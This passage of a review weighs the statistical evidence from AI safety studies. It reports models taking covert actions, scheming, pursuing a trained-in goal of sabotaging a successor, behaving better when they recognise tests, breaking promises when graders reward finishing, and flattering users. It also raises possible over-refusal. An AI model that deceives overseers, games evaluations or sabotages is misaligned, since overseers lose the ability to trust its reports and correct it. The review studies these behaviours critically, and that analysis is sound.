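Training on sound medical advice also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 79% after training on sound advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. The harmful content accounts for about 16 points of the 25-point drop, but with only 35 questions, this split is very imprecise.

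Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. Training on sound advice shifted this measurement about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, although sound advice didn't make the model's answers more self-interested. Such a measurement can show that training changed a model, but only a comparison with harmless training can show whether the change is bad.

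Choosing to measure self-interest could have exaggerated the result, because it had shown one of the largest falls among seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, about 18 points at 100% harmful data. Kaplan wrote new questions before measuring it again and found a smaller fall of 12 points, as the winner's curse would predict. The average across all seven behaviours had fallen by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

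The study gives strong evidence that harmful training data made these two models more self-interested. It tested small models and a deliberately harmful change, so it doesn't show how common hidden drift is after real safety interventions.

### Training models not to scheme

*Scheming* means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, announced a joint attempt to remove it through training. OpenAI announced the work in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, and Apollo Research in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

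The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, a team member says the team added this training to the production models. The "before" versions had therefore already been through OpenAI's usual safety training.

The tests counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers built independently of the training environments. OpenAI also ran an internal test called Chat Deception, with conversations that represent real use, such as ones where ChatGPT might falsely claim to have fixed some code.

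| | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% |

The reduction in deceptive chats was the largest of the three reductions in percentage points, but about one chat in seven was still deceptive afterwards. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger. It also warns that the two kinds of test use different methods and aren't directly comparable.

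The announcements omit the number of responses, any intervals, the results of each evaluation, whether the analysis was paired and how the researchers checked the labels. Still, chance is a poor explanation for falls this large. Even with only one response per environment, o3 would have taken about 23 covert actions before the training and one afterwards. If the one afterwards was in a different environment from the other 23, the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.000003.

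The roughly thirtyfold reduction that OpenAI reports is much less certain than the fact that the rate fell, because its size depends on the very low rate of 0.4% after training. If, for illustration, that rate came from 4 covert actions in 1,000 independent responses, its 95% interval would be 0.1% to 1.0%, and the reduction could be anything from 13-fold to about 120-fold.

A later result is also hard to judge without counts. When the researchers gave the retrained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research describes this as a slight degradation. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 3,400 independent responses from each version.

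In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, creating a model with a known fault, much as Kaplan did. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but Apollo Research still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers didn't train the model to resist the anti-scheming training, which would have been a harder test.

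### How much recognition of the tests could explain

The researchers wanted to know whether the fall was partly due to the models recognising the tests, so they first counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated. For o3, the share of responses that did so rose from 2.3% before the anti-scheming training to 4.5% after it. For o4-mini, it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%.

The researchers then edited o3's reasoning to see whether thoughts about being tested affected its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed these thoughts and less common when they added them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the thoughts were present. Recognising a test can therefore reduce covert actions, which could explain part of the fall.

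A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the drop *stated* recognition of a test could explain. If every response from the retrained o3 that mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, its rate would have been 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still well below 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before retraining. Both models would still have improved under this extreme assumption, but by far less than thirtyfold.

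However, the calculation can't account for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer, even though they never mentioned being tested. The review describes the overall evidence as mixed. It also cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stating that they were being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved.

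Kaplan similarly found that when the prompt included 100 examples of harmful medical advice, the unmodified Qwen mentioned on 75% of the questions that it was being tested, compared with 39% when the examples were sound. Its self-interest score hardly changed. Recognising a test may matter more for some models and tests than for others, and the edited reasoning is direct evidence that it mattered for o3.

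Recognition of tests also increases without anti-scheming training. Apollo Research found that the share of responses mentioning evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental run that trained only capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed up this result in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In the version of the post on OpenAI's site, they report that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during capability training of o3 and newer models, in games and capability tests as well as in safety tests.

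### Later evidence on what the training rewarded

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied the related problem of a model that does whatever it thinks will get a high score. When the grader rewards honesty, such a model behaves the same as an honest one. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards honesty, and another copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost.

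They applied this to versions of o3 from capability training that had received no safety training, and gave each version a task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

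Each rate comes from about 300 responses, so the usual formula gives 95% intervals of about 9 to 23 points for the early difference and 73 to 83 points for the late one. These intervals account only for random variation in the responses, not for variation between training runs.

In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because both made honesty more prominent. Comparing either copy with the original model would have mixed this general effect with the effect of the belief about the grader, so it was important to compare the two copies with each other.

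Højmark and colleagues didn't retest the models with anti-scheming training, so their result doesn't disprove the 2025 improvement. They report that the 2025 training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. The 2025 results support the claim that the training greatly reduced covert actions in these tests. It is still unknown how much of the reduction would remain in situations that the models don't recognise as tests.

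### ChatGPT in sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, the example at the start, did reach ordinary users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence for the update's effect. Automated graders scored the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations, OpenAI estimated the change in real traffic, and clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows the reduction in unsatisfactory responses for each.

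| | Automated tests | Real traffic | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8%, a fall of 89% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9%, a fall of 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3%, a fall of 94% | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

Only the automated tests come with enough information for an interval. Each contained "more than 1,000" conversations. With exactly 1,000 independent conversations, one response to each and no pairing, the falls in percentage points and their 95% intervals would be:

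- 65 points for psychosis and mania (62 to 68);
- 14 points for self-harm (11 to 17);
- 47 points for emotional reliance (44 to 50).

More conversations would narrow these intervals, and pairing probably would too. If some conversations were related, the intervals would be wider, but hardly by enough to cast doubt on the first or last decrease.

The choice of conversations is a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance consist of cases that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI then ran the tests on the August version instead of reusing those bad answers, which avoided regression to the mean. The tests still favour the new version because they concentrate on older models' weaknesses and leave out conversations that only the new version gets wrong.

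OpenAI doesn't report how often the automated graders agreed with clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so their judgments don't provide an undisputed standard for checking the graders. The model also learned to follow the same guidelines that define a good response, and may have picked up phrases that the graders score highly. The clinicians found smaller reductions than the graders did, but they used a different baseline, so the difference doesn't establish that the graders were too lenient.

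The clinicians' results include sample sizes but no rates, which isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval. Suppose half of the 677 responses came from each model. If the undesired rate fell from 50% to 30.5%, the 39% reduction would have an interval from 26% to 50%. If it fell from 10% to 6.1%, the interval would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase.

### What the traffic estimates leave out

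The traffic estimates are closest to what matters for users, but they are the hardest to check. OpenAI gives no counts, rates or intervals for them, and doesn't explain how it made the two periods comparable. The estimate for self-harm also covers additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new model.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or about 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It acknowledges that its detection system produces false positives and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. A change in which conversations the system flags could therefore look like a change in how well ChatGPT responds to them.

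Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT responds to conspiracy theories and delusions, using 14 opening prompts and a language model that played the user for 20 turns. They compared their results from early October 2025 with results that another project had collected in mid-August through the same GPT-5 endpoint. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging a delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed.

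GPT-4o, which both projects also tested through its programming interface, behaved about the same in August and October, so the grader or the simulated user probably didn't cause the reversal. The timing fits OpenAI's update, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether the update was the cause, and another unannounced change to the address could explain the result.

In the same study, GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the ChatGPT website than through the programming interface, which most evaluators use. On the website it still averaged nearly one flattering or overly agreeable remark per turn. An evaluation through the programming interface could therefore overstate how well the model treats ordinary users.

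### Possible side effects of the update

The OpenAI addendum also covers behaviours the update didn't target. Scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and fell in one, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. Without the number of prompts in each category, readers can't tell whether a change that small is noise. On a test of images related to planning attacks, the score fell from 100% to 99.5%, which could be a single failure in 200.

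SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, has about 4,000 questions, so rough intervals can be calculated from the published scores. The share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44% (unpaired interval −4.2 to +0.2 points), and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52% (+0.8 to +5.2 points, p ≈ 0.007). The addendum contains 25 comparisons, so the rise in wrong answers wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction, though a paired analysis might be more precise. Rounding in the published scores alone means the rise could be anywhere between 2 and 4 points. The result is a reason to test the two versions again, but it doesn't prove that the safety update made ChatGPT less accurate.

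Neither document reports whether the new version refuses more harmless requests, or gives crisis advice to people who are merely sad. The scores would not show this, because a model that gave every user a helpline number could do very well on many of these tests.

Later publications make it easier to continue such comparisons, but checking them is little easier. In the system card addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI added its mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard evaluation before release. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the addendum gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. In a later safety update, OpenAI described responses in everyday chats as "broadly comparable" with and without the new feature. Readers need a margin and an interval to judge a claim like that.

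There is very strong evidence that the October version did much better on OpenAI's chosen tests. The traffic estimates and the outside audit make it plausible that the model also improved for users, but the published figures can't confirm by how much.

| | Kaplan | Anti-scheming training | ChatGPT update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Harmful and sound training data, two small models | o3 and o4-mini before and after training | GPT-5 of August 15 and October 3; GPT-4o for clinicians |
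| Sample | 30 questions in 6 wordings, answered twice, on the main test | Over 180 environments; responses not given | Over 1,000 conversations per automated test; no traffic counts |
| Paired | Yes | Not stated in the announcements | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, null tests, minimum detectable changes | None in the announcements | None |
| Check on the judge | 60 responses, 20 with a human reviewer; second judge | Not described in the announcements | Agreement among clinicians only |
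| Main result | −1.2 points with reasoning on, −30.4 with it off | 13% to 0.4%; 8.7% to 0.3% | 65–80% fewer poor responses in traffic |
| Supported conclusion | Harmful data changed the model, but reasoning hid it | Covert actions fell sharply in the tests | Responses improved greatly on hard test cases |
| Main gap | Larger models and real safety interventions | Behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test | Size of the effect in real use; wrongful refusals |
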